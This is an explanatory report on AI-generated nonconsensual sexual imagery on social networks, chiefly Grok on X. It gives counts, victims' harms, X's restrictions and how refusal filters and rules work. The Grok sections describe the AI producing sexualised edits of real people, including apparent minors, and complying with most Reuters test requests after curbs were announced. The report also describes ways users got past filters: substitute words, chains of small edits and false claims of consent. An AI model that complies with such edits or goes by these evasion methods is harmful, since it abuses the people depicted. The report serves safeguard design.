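# Preventing Nonconsensual Sexual Imagery in Image Generators Built into Social Networks

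## What the images are and what changes inside a social network

Nonconsensual sexual imagery is any nude or sexualised depiction of a real, identifiable person made or shared without that person's consent. Researchers and lawmakers also call it nonconsensual intimate imagery, image-based sexual abuse or, when software fabricated the picture, a sexual deepfake. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett), a study of how victims report such pictures, applies the term to private photographs, doctored photographs and wholly synthetic images. This report covers the AI-made kind, much of which comes from nudification, which means editing a photograph of a clothed person so that they appear naked or nearly so.

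Some social networks now have a built-in AI image generator, and its output can go straight into a public post. The best-known example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which answers users publicly on the network X. From late 2025, many users used it to sexualise pictures of real people.

### Consent, age and the edges of the category

Consent separates this abuse from lawful adult content, but an image doesn't show whether the person in it consented. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected public conversations with Grok in February and March 2026 and confirmed 1,526 in which a user asked for an intimate picture and Grok made it. The user wrote as the person in the photograph in 57 of these and about someone else in the other 1,469. Neither wording establishes whether the person consented, since anyone can claim to be the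 person in a photograph. A network that permits adult content therefore cannot identify the abusive pictures just by looking at them.

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable adult without consent, subject to further conditions such as harm or an intent to harm. Consent to making a picture does not count as consent to publishing it, and people who publish such pictures of themselves are exempt. The offence covers only forgeries that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic picture. Researchers' counts cover more than this. Many of the requests that Fontana and colleagues counted were for tighter clothes, a different pose or thinner fabric, with no nudity.

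Sexual images of children fall under separate, much stricter laws, and consent is irrelevant. The federal offence for adult forgeries begins at publication, but for child sexual abuse material the FBI lists production, distribution, receipt, possession and access with intent to view as crimes. It counts realistic computer-generated images as such material. It cites a child psychiatrist in North Carolina who was sentenced to 40 years for sexual exploitation of a minor and for using a web-based AI application to turn photographs of clothed minors into abuse material.

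This strictness makes safeguards harder to test. Developers normally test a safeguard by trying to defeat it, but here a developer who succeeds may have produced illegal material. The researcher Riana Pfefferkorn told Tech Policy Press that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" and wants Congress to protect them from prosecution. Published failure rates therefore come mostly from tests on adults, who are often not real people.

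### How a model edits a photograph

Earlier deepfakes moved a person's face onto another body in an existing pornographic picture or film, whereas nudification keeps the face and replaces the body. *BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026), a test of defences against such edits, describes inpainting, the technique behind many nudification tools. The model receives a photograph, a mask that marks the pixels to replace, and a short text. It is a diffusion model, meaning that in training it learned to turn random noise into pictures by removing a little of the noise at a time. For an edit, it starts the masked region from noise and removes that noise over several dozen steps (50 in the paper's tests). At every step, it uses the text to guide what appears in the region and the surrounding pixels to match the light, skin tone and posture. The face and the background stay as they were.

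A photograph of a clothed person holds no record of what is under the clothes, so the model generates a body based on the pictures it trained on. The result is false, but it shows a particular person and can look like a photograph. Qiwei and colleagues judge the success of such an edit by how sexualised, natural and recognisable it is, and they consider a defence insufficient if it scrambles the face but leaves the sexualised body.

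Users of chat-based editors don't have to draw a mask over the area to be edited. They supply a photograph and an instruction, and the software determines what to change. It handles a request to recolour a jacket in the same way, so the wording of a request can look harmless until someone reads it with the attached picture.

### From four steps to one public post

Fontana and colleagues describe the four steps people used to follow to produce this material and compare that process with what happens on X.

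| Step | With separate tools | With a built-in generator |
|---|---|---|
| Find a tool | Look for a nudification site, an app or a specially trained model | The tool belongs to a network the user already has open |
| Obtain a photograph | Save the person's picture and upload it | The picture is often in a post on the same network |
| Generate | In private | In a public thread, as a reply |
| Distribute | Post or send the picture somewhere else | The reply is already a post |

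The row on finding a tool matters less than some others, because tools were easy to find well before networks offered their own. Harlan and colleagues cite a count of more than 24 million unique visitors to nudification services in September 2023. For *There is nothing fake about the harm*, Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten Australians in 2024 who had made, shared or threatened to make or share sexual deepfakes. One had found a tool through a web search, uploaded the picture and let the software do the rest.

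The bigger change is that a picture is shown to people as soon as it is made. A picture made in private may stay private, and its maker has time to reconsider. One of the ten told Flynn and colleagues that he worried about what he had done only after he went home. Another had assumed the picture would never get back to the woman it showed. That assumption fails when a picture appears as a reply beneath the woman's own photograph, where she and her followers can see it.

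It is harder to say how much of the abuse on X is new. The data from Fontana and colleagues cannot show how many of these users would otherwise have gone to a nudification site, and do not cover private use of Grok or later resharing.

### Harm to the people depicted

Flynn and colleagues also interviewed 15 adults who had been targeted. They described anxiety, depression, shame, and withdrawal from friends and social media, which largely matches earlier research on leaked private photographs. One woman's manager followed a fake subscription page in her name and thought she ran it as a side job. Another woman, who worked with children in a small community, feared losing her job if anyone reported her. "The unknown stuff kills you as much as the image that goes out," she said, describing the harm of not knowing who had seen the picture.

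Victims of fabricated images, unlike victims of leaked photographs, have to prove that the body is not theirs. One interviewee dreaded explaining this to a male police officer and did not know how he could confirm it. Flynn and colleagues point to experiments in which people kept relying on a deepfake after learning that it was fake, so a label or a correction may not undo the damage. The interviews cover only fifteen volunteers, so they cannot establish how common these problems are, and they took place before the Grok episode.

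*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports on a mid-2023 survey of 16,693 adults in ten countries. Eight per cent said that someone had altered an image to show them nude or in a sexual way without permission, a question that covers manual retouching as well as AI. Across all the forms of image abuse in the survey, 61.4% of victims reported at least one harm and 33.4% reported harm to their mental health. Women were 1.69 times as likely as men to report harm to their mental health. The harm figures describe each victim's most significant experience, whatever its form, so they are only a rough guide to the effects of AI-made pictures.

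Umbach and colleagues coded 274 answers from victims in that survey who had ticked "other" when asked about harms. Of these answers, 74% described no impact, and some of the people who gave them explained that the pictures had never circulated. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that circulation causes much of the harm. When a built-in generator publishes a picture as a public post, the picture circulates from the start.

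Other estimates of prevalence vary widely. Flynn and colleagues cite studies that put the share of adults with such an experience between 1.8% and 14.1%, and the review *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence* attributes part of the confusion to researchers counting deepfakes together with other image abuse. Jacob Paul reported for the broadcaster LBC that, in a survey of 1,700 people in England and Wales, 7% said someone had used their identity in a sexual or intimate deepfake.

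The public condemns the practice but underestimates its harm. In that survey, reported in *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes* (Desroches, Hull and colleagues, 2025), 92% called sexual deepfakes harmful, yet most respondents thought having a phone stolen was worse. In an American survey of teenagers by Common Sense Media, 23% considered AI nudes less harmful than real ones "because no one gets hurt". Desroches and colleagues warn that such attitudes can discourage victims from going to the police. In the ten-country survey, 30.9% of victims had told nobody, which limits any safeguard that depends on a report.

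According to *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), people also use AI tools to make new sexual images of children who were abused in the past, including children whose images investigators have already catalogued for detection.

### Where a platform can intervene

With separate tools, a social network sees only a finished upload of unknown origin. A company that runs both the network and the generator handles the request, the source photograph, the output and the post, and it can act on each. In the order in which an image meets them, the safeguards are:

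1. **Refusing the request.** In a pre-generation refusal, the system examines the text and any attached photographs and declines before it makes an image.
2. **Checking the finished image.** An output classifier is a model that examines the result and decides whether the user may see or post it.
3. **Protecting the person's likeness.** These measures depend on who is in the picture: consent checks, face matching, opt-outs, and protective noise, which consists of small changes to a photograph meant to make AI edits of it fail.
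4. **Matching known images.** A perceptual hash is a short code computed from an image that stays nearly the same after resizing or recompression. A hash registry is a shared list of such codes for reported images, and platforms check uploads against it.
5. **Limiting spread after posting.** The platform can restrict how far a post travels, and it can remove the post and its copies.

The order is approximate. A person adds protective noise before publishing a photograph, and so before anyone asks for an edit, while a platform can match faces before or after generation. A network without a generator can still use hash matching and removal, but it receives no image requests that it could refuse.

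### Measuring a safeguard

A made-up example introduces the terms used to judge all of these. Suppose users send a generator 10,000 requests, and the rules disallow 1,000 of them. The base rate, which is the disallowed share before any safeguard acts, is 10%. A filter then sorts the requests as follows.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Permitted | 900 | 8,100 | 9,000 |

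The filter catches 900 of the 1,000 disallowed requests, so its recall is 90%. The other 10% get past it, which is its evasion rate. It also wrongly flags 900 of the 9,000 permitted requests, a false positive rate of 10%. Of its 1,800 flags, 900 are correct, so its precision is 50%.

If the rules disallow only 100 of the 10,000 requests, the same filter catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 990 of the other 9,900, so its precision drops to about 8%. With recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*, precision equals *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). When abuse is rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless the false positive rate is tiny.

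Fontana and colleagues had this problem in their own study. They used a model that reads both text and images to check 50,041 conversations in which Grok had produced a picture. It flagged 2,643, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of those. The 1,117 mistakes were only about 2.3% of the innocent conversations, but abuse appeared in roughly 3% of all conversations, so just 58% of the flags were correct. The researchers had one person review every flagged case so that fewer people would see the material.

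The model's recall was above 98% on 200 conversations that the researchers checked by hand, but its true recall is probably lower. Half of those conversations came from the ones the model had flagged, while in the full set unflagged conversations outnumbered flagged ones by about eighteen to one. Each miss in the sample therefore represents several hundred in the full set. The 3% counts pictures that Grok made after X had announced restrictions and leaves out every request that Grok refused, so it is not strictly a base rate either.

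An evasion rate also depends on whether one counts requests or users. A filter that lets through 10% of disallowed requests stops fewer than 90% of the users who make them, because a refused user can try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, a user who tried five times would have about a 41% chance of succeeding at least once.

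## Grok on X: what was made before and after the restrictions

Grok's replies on X are public, so outsiders can count its pictures, which they cannot do with a private app. Several groups counted them in the weeks around New Year 2026, when the abuse peaked. Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology sampled the account again in February and March, after X had announced its restrictions.

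### From the edit button to the January restrictions

X users could change other people's pictures with Grok months before the scandal. According to Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people’s images with Grok* (2025), the mobile app had offered this since at least April 2025, in a menu that opened when a user pressed and held an image. Users could also tag the Grok account under a post and type the change they wanted. The European nonprofit AI Forensics reports in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) that requests to undress people this way escalated throughout December.

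Around 24 December, X added an edit button to the pictures on its website. The button worked on anyone's post, and people who posted pictures could not opt out, according to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025). Creative Bloq reported that Elon Musk promoted the feature on Christmas Day.

On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, New York Times, 2026) uses image counts from Tweet Binder, an analytics company that collects posts on X. The Grok account made 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million between 31 December and 8 January, about fourteen times as many. The website's button was only a week old when Musk posted, and it was the New Year holiday, so the timing cannot show how much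 of the rise was due to him.

The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article, describes what happened to a 23-year-old student who had posted a photograph of herself with her boyfriend at a bar. Two strangers used Grok to remove the boyfriend and then to show her in less clothing. She found the results on New Year's Day.

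The tool showed little sign of change in the first days of January. The Grok account posted that it had found "lapses in safeguards" and was fixing them (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, DW). A chatbot runs the account, so the post is poor evidence of what the company was doing. On 3 January Musk wrote that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it.

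X then limited image-making through the Grok account to paying subscribers. Conger and colleagues date the change to 8 January, while most other reports give 9 January. Fortune published *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) by 7:05 a.m. New York time on 9 January, so the change probably took effect overnight. Lawmakers and victims called the limit insulting and ineffective. AI Forensics found that verified users accounted for 22% of the images before the limit and virtually all of them afterwards. The limit therefore shut out the users who had made about four-fifths of the images, whatever they had been making, and let subscribers continue.

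The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a research group, argues in *Grok'd* that a platform can trace paying users more easily, and that banned users find it harder to return when a new account needs billing details. Charging can therefore help, but only if the platform acts against the subscribers it can identify.

On the evening of 14 January X announced a second set of measures. It said that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis", for subscribers as well as everyone else. It also promised to block users from generating such pictures in places where they are illegal. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X Says It Will (Sort of) Crack Down* worked out which ways of reaching Grok each measure covered:

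| Way of reaching Grok | Subscribers only | Block on editing real people into revealing clothes | Block on generating such pictures where they are illegal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging the Grok account in a post | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grok tab inside X | No | No | Yes |
| Separate Grok website and app | No | No | No |

The measures did not all work immediately. Matthews (2026) found for the Washington Times that free users could still change pictures with the edit button on the afternoon of 15 January. A week after the announcement, Conger and colleagues wrote that the Grok account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still made pictures of women in other close-fitting clothes.

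### How many pictures, and of what

The largest estimate is in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The nonprofit drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok's account made in the 11 days from 29 December, and sorted them with the help of an AI tool. It classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised and estimated a total of 3,002,712, according to the table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, an image counted if it was photorealistic and showed a person in a sexual position or situation, a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or sexual fluids.

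Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images containing women among 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, and another to judge whether those images were sexual. The journalists then checked a selection by eye. They estimated that at least 41% of the 525,000 were sexual images of women. That share of the 4.4 million images is at least 1.8 million.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for AI Forensics, gives the earliest count. It covers 20,000 images that the Grok account made for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January. Google's Gemini model judged whether each image showed a person, and recorded the person's clothing and apparent age and gender. It found a person in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, in 53% of the images, and a manual check of 100 images was consistent with this. Public figures appeared in only 6% of the images, so most of the people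 shown were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

| Count | Period | Images examined | What counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% | None given |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 | Sexual images of women | At least 41% | At least 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days from 29 December | 20,000 | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% | About 3 million |

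The totals of 4.4 and 4.6 million images are close, so the gap between 1.8 and 3 million comes almost entirely from the share of images counted as sexualised. Part of the gap exists because the journalists counted only women. In Bouchaud's sample, women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire, so women in minimal attire appeared in roughly 43% of all images, close to the journalists' 41%. If the same proportion held in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample, about 53% of its images would be sexualised pictures of women. The remaining 12-point difference from the journalists' share probably comes from the Center's broad definition, which includes all swimwear and any sexual pose, and from the journalists' conservative estimate.

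Neither 3 million nor 1.8 million is a count of nonconsensual sexual imagery. The Center for Countering Digital Hate looked only at finished images, not at the requests or the original photographs, so its total mixes edits of strangers' photographs with edits people made of themselves, pictures of invented people made from text alone, and photographs of people already wearing swimsuits. As SpaceDaily notes, the Center did not say how many images lacked the consent of the people in them. The total also leaves out pictures that degrade someone without being sexual.

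Other evidence suggests that strangers' photographs made up much of the total. Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. Of these, 95.3% were replies, and 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the original poster. At least a quarter of the mentions asked for an image. The reply figures cover every use of Grok, including fact-checking, so they do not show how many of the image requests involved somebody else's picture.

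CIR collected 1,625 requests from a single hour on 7 January. Of these, 72% concerned images of women, and 98% of the requests about women were sexualised, compared with 66% of those about men. Because of limits on access to X's data, CIR had to search by keyword, so the 98% partly reflects its search terms. The sample is more useful for comparing requests about women with those about men. Requests about men more often aimed at ridicule, including racial and ethnic caricature.

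### The 101 images of apparent children

The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 101 sexualised images of apparent children in its random sample of 20,000 images and scaled that count up to an estimate of 23,338. Another random sample of the same size would have produced a somewhat different count. The standard error of the count is √(*np*(1 − *p*)), where *n* is the sample size, 20,000, and *p* is the share of these images in the sample, 101 / 20,000 or 0.505%. This gives a standard error of about 10. The 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the count, from about 81 to 121 images in the sample.

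Each image in the sample represents about 231 of the 4.6 million, so the range for the whole period is roughly 18,800 to 27,900. The last three digits of the published figure are therefore not meaningful. The same calculation for the 65% gives a margin of only 0.7 percentage points, or about 30,000 images either way on a total of 3 million.

Classification mistakes could matter more than chance. Age is hard to judge from a picture, and sexualised images of children are rare in the sample, so wrongly including even a small share of the other images would greatly inflate the count. If the sorting wrongly put one in 400 of the remaining 19,899 images into this group, about 50 of the 101 would be mistakes. Any sexualised images of children that the sorting missed would make the true number higher.

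Bouchaud's figure is much lower. Gemini classified 2% of that sample as showing people aged 18 or younger, and a manual review of those images found 30 of girls or very young women in minimal attire. That is 0.15% of the sample, or about 7,000 images if the same share applies to all 4.6 million. Allowing for chance, the share could be between about 0.10% and 0.20%, compared with 0.41% to 0.60% for the other group, so chance alone cannot explain the gap. The two groups used different definitions and tools to judge age, and Bouchaud's collection ended a week earlier. It is safer to say that the account made thousands of such images, possibly more than 20,000, than to rely on either number.

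### 6,700 an hour

Genevieve Oh, who researches social media and deepfakes, analysed what the Grok account posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. The original report, Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), gives her count of sexualised images as "about 6,700 every hour", or about 161,000 over the day. Some later accounts give 6,700 as the day's total.

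Reading the 6,700 figure as an hourly count also fits the other estimates. The estimate by Conger and colleagues works out to about 8,300 images an hour, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate's to about 11,400. A total of 6,700 a day would be about one-thirtieth of the estimate by Conger and colleagues.

Oh also calculated that 85% of all Grok's images were sexualised, a higher share than any other group found. If that share and the hourly figure describe the same data, she saw about 7,900 images an hour, while the Tweet Binder total averages about 20,000 an hour. She probably captured only part of the output, and The Star does not explain how she identified the images, so the 85% deserves less weight than the other shares. The Star also reports that the five other leading websites for such content averaged 79 new images an hour.

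Copyleaks, a company that sells AI detection, made a much lower estimate of roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, according to Indicator. Copyleaks called the estimate conservative, and it covers only the images the company observed on the first day of the surge.

### What changed in mid-January

The nearest thing to a like-for-like comparison comes from AI Forensics, which looked at the Grok account again on 13 and 14 January. It found people in minimal attire in fewer than 10% of images, down from about half in its first sample. The group takes this as a sign that X had put some safeguards in place.

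The share had already fallen when X announced its block on the evening of 14 January. X may have switched the block on before announcing it, or the subscriber limit may have changed who was asking, and subscribers may have wanted different pictures. The measure also depends on clothing, so a filter that stopped bikinis but let through sexual poses would score well on it.

The improvement applied to Grok's public account on X. AI Forensics reported that people were using the separate Grok app and website to make far more explicit pictures, with full nudity and sexual acts. It analysed 2,000 conversations there and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. It does not explain how it selected the conversations, so this is weak evidence about ordinary use of the app.

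After the announcement, nine Reuters reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and told it, in invented scenarios, that the people pictured did not consent, as described in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). According to Android Headlines, Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts (82%) in the first round, in mid-January, though the rate might be higher or lower for other requests. Reuters also found that Grok's public account was no longer producing as many sexualised images, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

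Sexual deepfakes were still accessible on the separate website, Grok.com, in June. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) describes a Wired investigation that found dozens there, depicting celebrities and an American elected official. The investigation did not date the images, so some may predate the restrictions.

Meanwhile X kept building Grok into its product. In April it added a photo editor to the window where users write posts, with an option to change a picture by typing an instruction, Engadget reported in *X has a slightly more functional photo editor now*. Lawsuits over the January images were still arriving in November, when Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, according to Dupré (2026) in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*.

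### The Delft sample of February and March

In late 2025, Fontana and colleagues applied to X for data under Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets researchers ask large platforms for publicly available data to study systemic risks. X declined. The researchers then gathered the conversations without X's help, a method they concede probably broke its rules.

Researchers set up ten accounts that visited the page listing Grok's replies at random times every day from 19 February to 27 March 2026. Each visit retrieved the twenty or so most recent conversations. In total they collected 2,039,067 conversations, close to a random sample of Grok's public activity. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them, or 2.5%. In late December, by Bouchaud's count, at least a quarter of the posts mentioning Grok had asked for an image. Bouchaud counted requests rather than images made, but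 the drop is large enough to suggest that the subscriber limit had greatly reduced public image-making.

The researchers could still retrieve the pictures for 50,041 of these conversations and confirmed 1,526 cases among them, or 3.05%. Without the 57 cases in which users wrote as the person in the photograph, the share is 2.94%. The daily share was in the low single digits on most days, but it passed 4% on several and was slightly above 6% on one. More than a month after X announced its block, the sample contained about 41 cases a day. The researchers do not know what fraction of Grok's conversations they collected, so the total number of cases is higher by an unknown factor.

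#### What users asked for

The researchers had a language model summarise the 1,526 conversations and group the summaries by type of request. A conversation could belong to more than one type.

| Type of change | Share of the 1,526 conversations |
|---|---|
| More revealing clothing or more exposed skin | 60.4% |
| A sexualised outfit | 54.1% |
| Removing clothing or increasing nudity | 42.2% |
| A particular costume | 28.4% |
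| Added effects, objects or people | 25.5% |
| A different pose or angle | 20.2% |

Five less common types covered fabric, the cut of a garment, swimwear, body shape and facial expression. Three-quarters of the conversations combined two or more types.

X had named bikinis in its announcement, and swimwear appeared in only 5.2% of the cases. The block may have worked on swimwear while leaving other ways to make similar images, or users may have stopped asking for swimwear. The sample cannot distinguish these explanations. Fontana and colleagues conclude that a filter looking only for explicit words or nudity would miss much of this abuse.

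#### Who the targets and the requesters were

In 85.9% of the conversations, the target was one person. The model classified 80.9% of all targets as feminine-presenting, and these labels matched human judgement 99.5% of the time. It was much less accurate at identifying public figures. It labelled 25.1% of targets as content creators, 23.9% as celebrities and 22.7% as private individuals, but only 52% of its labels were correct in a sample the researchers checked. They consider the share of private individuals conservative, since the model may have placed some of them in other groups.

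A small number of people made many of the requests. Of the 19,998 users who had Grok make an image, 839 (4.2%) had at least one confirmed case. Of these, 669 had one case each, and the other 170 had 857 cases (56.2% of the total). The nine most active users had 309 cases, an average of about 34 each.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of what banning offenders might achieve. If X had removed each user after the first confirmed case and nobody had returned with a new account, the 170 repeat requesters would have had 170 cases instead of 857. That would have prevented 687 of the 1,526 cases, or 45%. The other 839 would still have happened, since each was its user's first. The real effect could be larger, because a user with several cases may appear only once in a partial sample. X had also restricted the account to subscribers by then, so these were presumably paying customers whom it could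 identify more easily than free users.

#### What the three per cent cannot show

The 3% figure is not comparable with January's 65%, 53% and 41%, so it does not show that the restrictions removed almost all the abuse. The January figures came from classifying finished images by clothing or sexual content, regardless of who had asked for them or whether the person was real. Fontana and colleagues counted only cases in which a user explicitly asked for an intimate picture of a real person and Grok complied. Under that definition, the January share would have been lower than any of the published figures, but nobody has measured by how much. Fontana and colleagues have no matching sample from before the restrictions and do not claim a rise or a fall.

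The 3% also doesn't measure how often requests evaded X's filter, because it leaves out every request that Grok refused. The same 3% is consistent with an evasion rate of 50% if Grok refused another 1,526 such requests, or about 1% if it refused 150,000.

The 1,436 conversations whose pictures had disappeared are a smaller source of uncertainty. Users or X may have removed those pictures, and abusive pictures could be more common among them. Even if all of them were abusive, the abusive share of the 51,477 would rise only to 5.8%.

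The count also depends on judgement, and a different reviewer might have confirmed a somewhat different number of cases. Three of the researchers independently labelled the 200 conversations they used to check the model. Their agreement on whether a user had requested an intimate picture scored 0.725, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed about whether some pictures showed a real person, whether the edited picture showed the same person as the original, and what counts as intimate.

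Some of the missing refusals may be text-only replies to requests for pictures among the other two million conversations, which the researchers did not analyse. Requests that Grok did not answer left no reply on the page they sampled, so a complete count of refusals would require X's own records.

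## Refusing the request before an image is made

X's main change in January 2026 was a rule that Grok's public account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. If the system correctly refuses a request before an image is made, there is no picture for anyone to save or post. But to do this, it has to predict from the request what the picture would show.

### From request to decision

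OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes the checks around ChatGPT's image generator. A generator built into a social network needs much the same checks.

The system first checks the text of the request. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 covers the April 2026 version, which used text classifiers. These models score a request for each forbidden category, and the system refuses when a score passes a threshold. By September, OpenAI was using a large language model to compare each request with the policy. A language model can apply a written rule to kinds of requests that its training examples didn't cover, though it usually needs more computing power than a classifier.

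A separate model then examines any attached photographs together with the text. To detect nudification requests, it has to judge whether the photograph shows a real person and whether that person is under 18. It can get both wrong, because a generated face can look like a photograph and a 17-year-old can look like a 19-year-old. A cautious operator treats doubtful cases as real people and as children, and so wrongly refuses some requests involving young-looking adults.

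In September, OpenAI said it analyzes the pictures and the prompt together to find malicious edits, a step that the April card does not mention. This matters a great deal for nudification, where the photograph is often an ordinary portrait and the instruction may be about clothes.

In a chat product, the assistant that talks to the user can also apply the policy by refusing a request, passing it on, or altering it so that the image follows the rules. OpenAI trained the "thinking" mode of Images 2.0, which reasons before it draws, to alter requests this way. When OpenAI tested prompts written to produce forbidden images, 22.0% of the pictures from the ordinary mode broke the rules before any filter acted, compared with 6.7% from thinking mode.

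Altering a request works well for a violent battle scene, which can lose its gore and still be useful to the person who asked. For a sexual edit of a real person, refusing outright is safer. A woman whose photograph a stranger has submitted probably doesn't want a tamer version either, and on X that version would appear beneath her own post.

Refusing requests outright works less well if the filter is poor, because it may let unsafe requests through unchanged. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* compared two image generators on a set of unsafe prompts. Google's Nano Banana Pro tended to alter requests quietly and gave safe results 52% of the time. Seedream 4.5 tended either to block a request or to let it through unchanged, and gave safe results 40% of the time. The images that got through were often highly toxic. Both generators had much of their trouble with violent and disturbing content, so these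 rates are a poor guide to how they handle requests for sexual images.

### Three possible rules

The checks can only enforce the rule a platform chooses. Three possible rules are bans on nudity, on sexualising real people, and on editing other people's photographs. The table applies each rule to the same seven requests. In the table, the ban on sexualising real people covers swimwear, as X's January rule did, and the platform cannot confirm that someone else agreed to an edit.

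| Request | Abusive? | No nudity | No sexualising real people | No editing other people's photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undress a stranger completely | Yes | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Put a stranger in underwear or a sexual pose | Yes | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Make an explicit picture of a named celebrity from text alone | Yes | Refused | Refused | Allowed |
| Show a shop's swimwear on a model who has agreed | No | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
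| Show the user herself in swimwear | No | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| Correct the colours in a friend's wedding photograph | No | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Draw a nude figure of an invented adult | No | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |

During the surge, Grok behaved much as it would under a ban on nudity. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Grok typically refused to make nude images but complied when users asked for revealing clothes. The millions of sexualised pictures made around New Year therefore appeared largely despite a limit on nudity. In the Delft sample, which dates from after X tightened the rules, a ban covering only requests to remove clothing or increase nudity would have missed at least 57.8% of the abusive conversations.

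The ban on sexualising real people fits the harm best, but someone has to decide what counts as sexualising, and even the Delft researchers disagreed about what counts as intimate. A filter can be only as consistent as the people who label its training examples and check its answers. A rule about clothing is easier to apply, but it leaves out poses and changes to body shape.

A social network can enforce the ban on editing other people's photographs more easily than a separate app can, because it knows which account posted a picture and which account is asking for the edit. If the accounts differ, it can refuse without judging whether the request is sexual. This would have stopped many requests on X, where nearly all the replies that mentioned Grok came from someone other than the original poster. It would also block harmless jokes, restorations and colour corrections. The check fails when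 someone posts another person's photograph from their own account and then asks for the edit, because the accounts match.

A platform can also combine these rules. It could refuse every sexualising edit when the requester's account differs from the poster's, allow everyone to make ordinary edits, and let people try on swimwear in photographs they posted themselves. This would remove most of the wrongful refusals in the table. It would still miss users who upload someone else's picture and say it is their own.

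### Why word lists fail

The simplest way to enforce any of these rules is to refuse requests that contain certain words, but users get round this by choosing others. Lefkowitz (2026), cited by Fontana and colleagues, audited 43 incidents in which Grok sexualised particular people and documented substitute terms that users had adopted. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes a Wired investigation that found the same tactic in Grok's separate image tool. An operator can block the substitutes too, but many are ordinary words, so each addition blocks more innocent requests.

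Even a complete list of sexual words would miss requests whose meaning depends on something outside the text. For example, asking to shorten a garment is routine if the photograph shows a mannequin but can be abusive if it shows a classmate.

The meaning missing from the text may also be in a second picture. Modern image generators accept several pictures at once, and one can supply the outfit or pose to copy. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) describes testing one of Google's image models on edits that combine up to 14 product pictures. A retailer needs this to show a range of products, but the text of such a request may describe almost nothing about the result. The system has to assess what all the pictures would produce together.

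Earlier turns in a conversation matter because a user can ask for a series of small changes. If a system compares each new picture only with the one before it and allows any change up to some amount *d*, then after *n* edits the picture may differ from the original photograph by as much as *nd*, though no single edit broke the rule. Comparing every version with the original solves this, provided the system still has the original. In a public thread, earlier edits may come from other users, so the platform has to track the picture's edits as well as the current user's requests.

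Fontana and colleagues gave their detection model the earlier posts, the request and Grok's reply together, and they argue that safeguards should also work on whole conversations. However, their model also received the finished picture, which isn't available to a system that has to refuse a request before an image is made.

### Why consent cannot be read from a picture

Suppose a woman asks a friend to generate an image of her in a swimsuit, and a stalker requests the same kind of image of another woman. The photographs can be alike in every relevant way, and the instructions can be identical. A filter that gets the same input in both cases will produce the same result, which will be wrong in one of them. Better training cannot fix this, because the input does not show whether the woman consented. At most, a filter can estimate how often requests of this kind are consensual and act on that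 estimate.

The text of a request sometimes contains evidence about consent, but a platform should not trust all such statements equally. A user who writes that the person has not agreed has little reason to lie, so the system should refuse, but a user who writes that the person has agreed may be lying to get the picture. If posing as the person in the photograph reliably unlocked sexual edits, more abusers would presumably do it.

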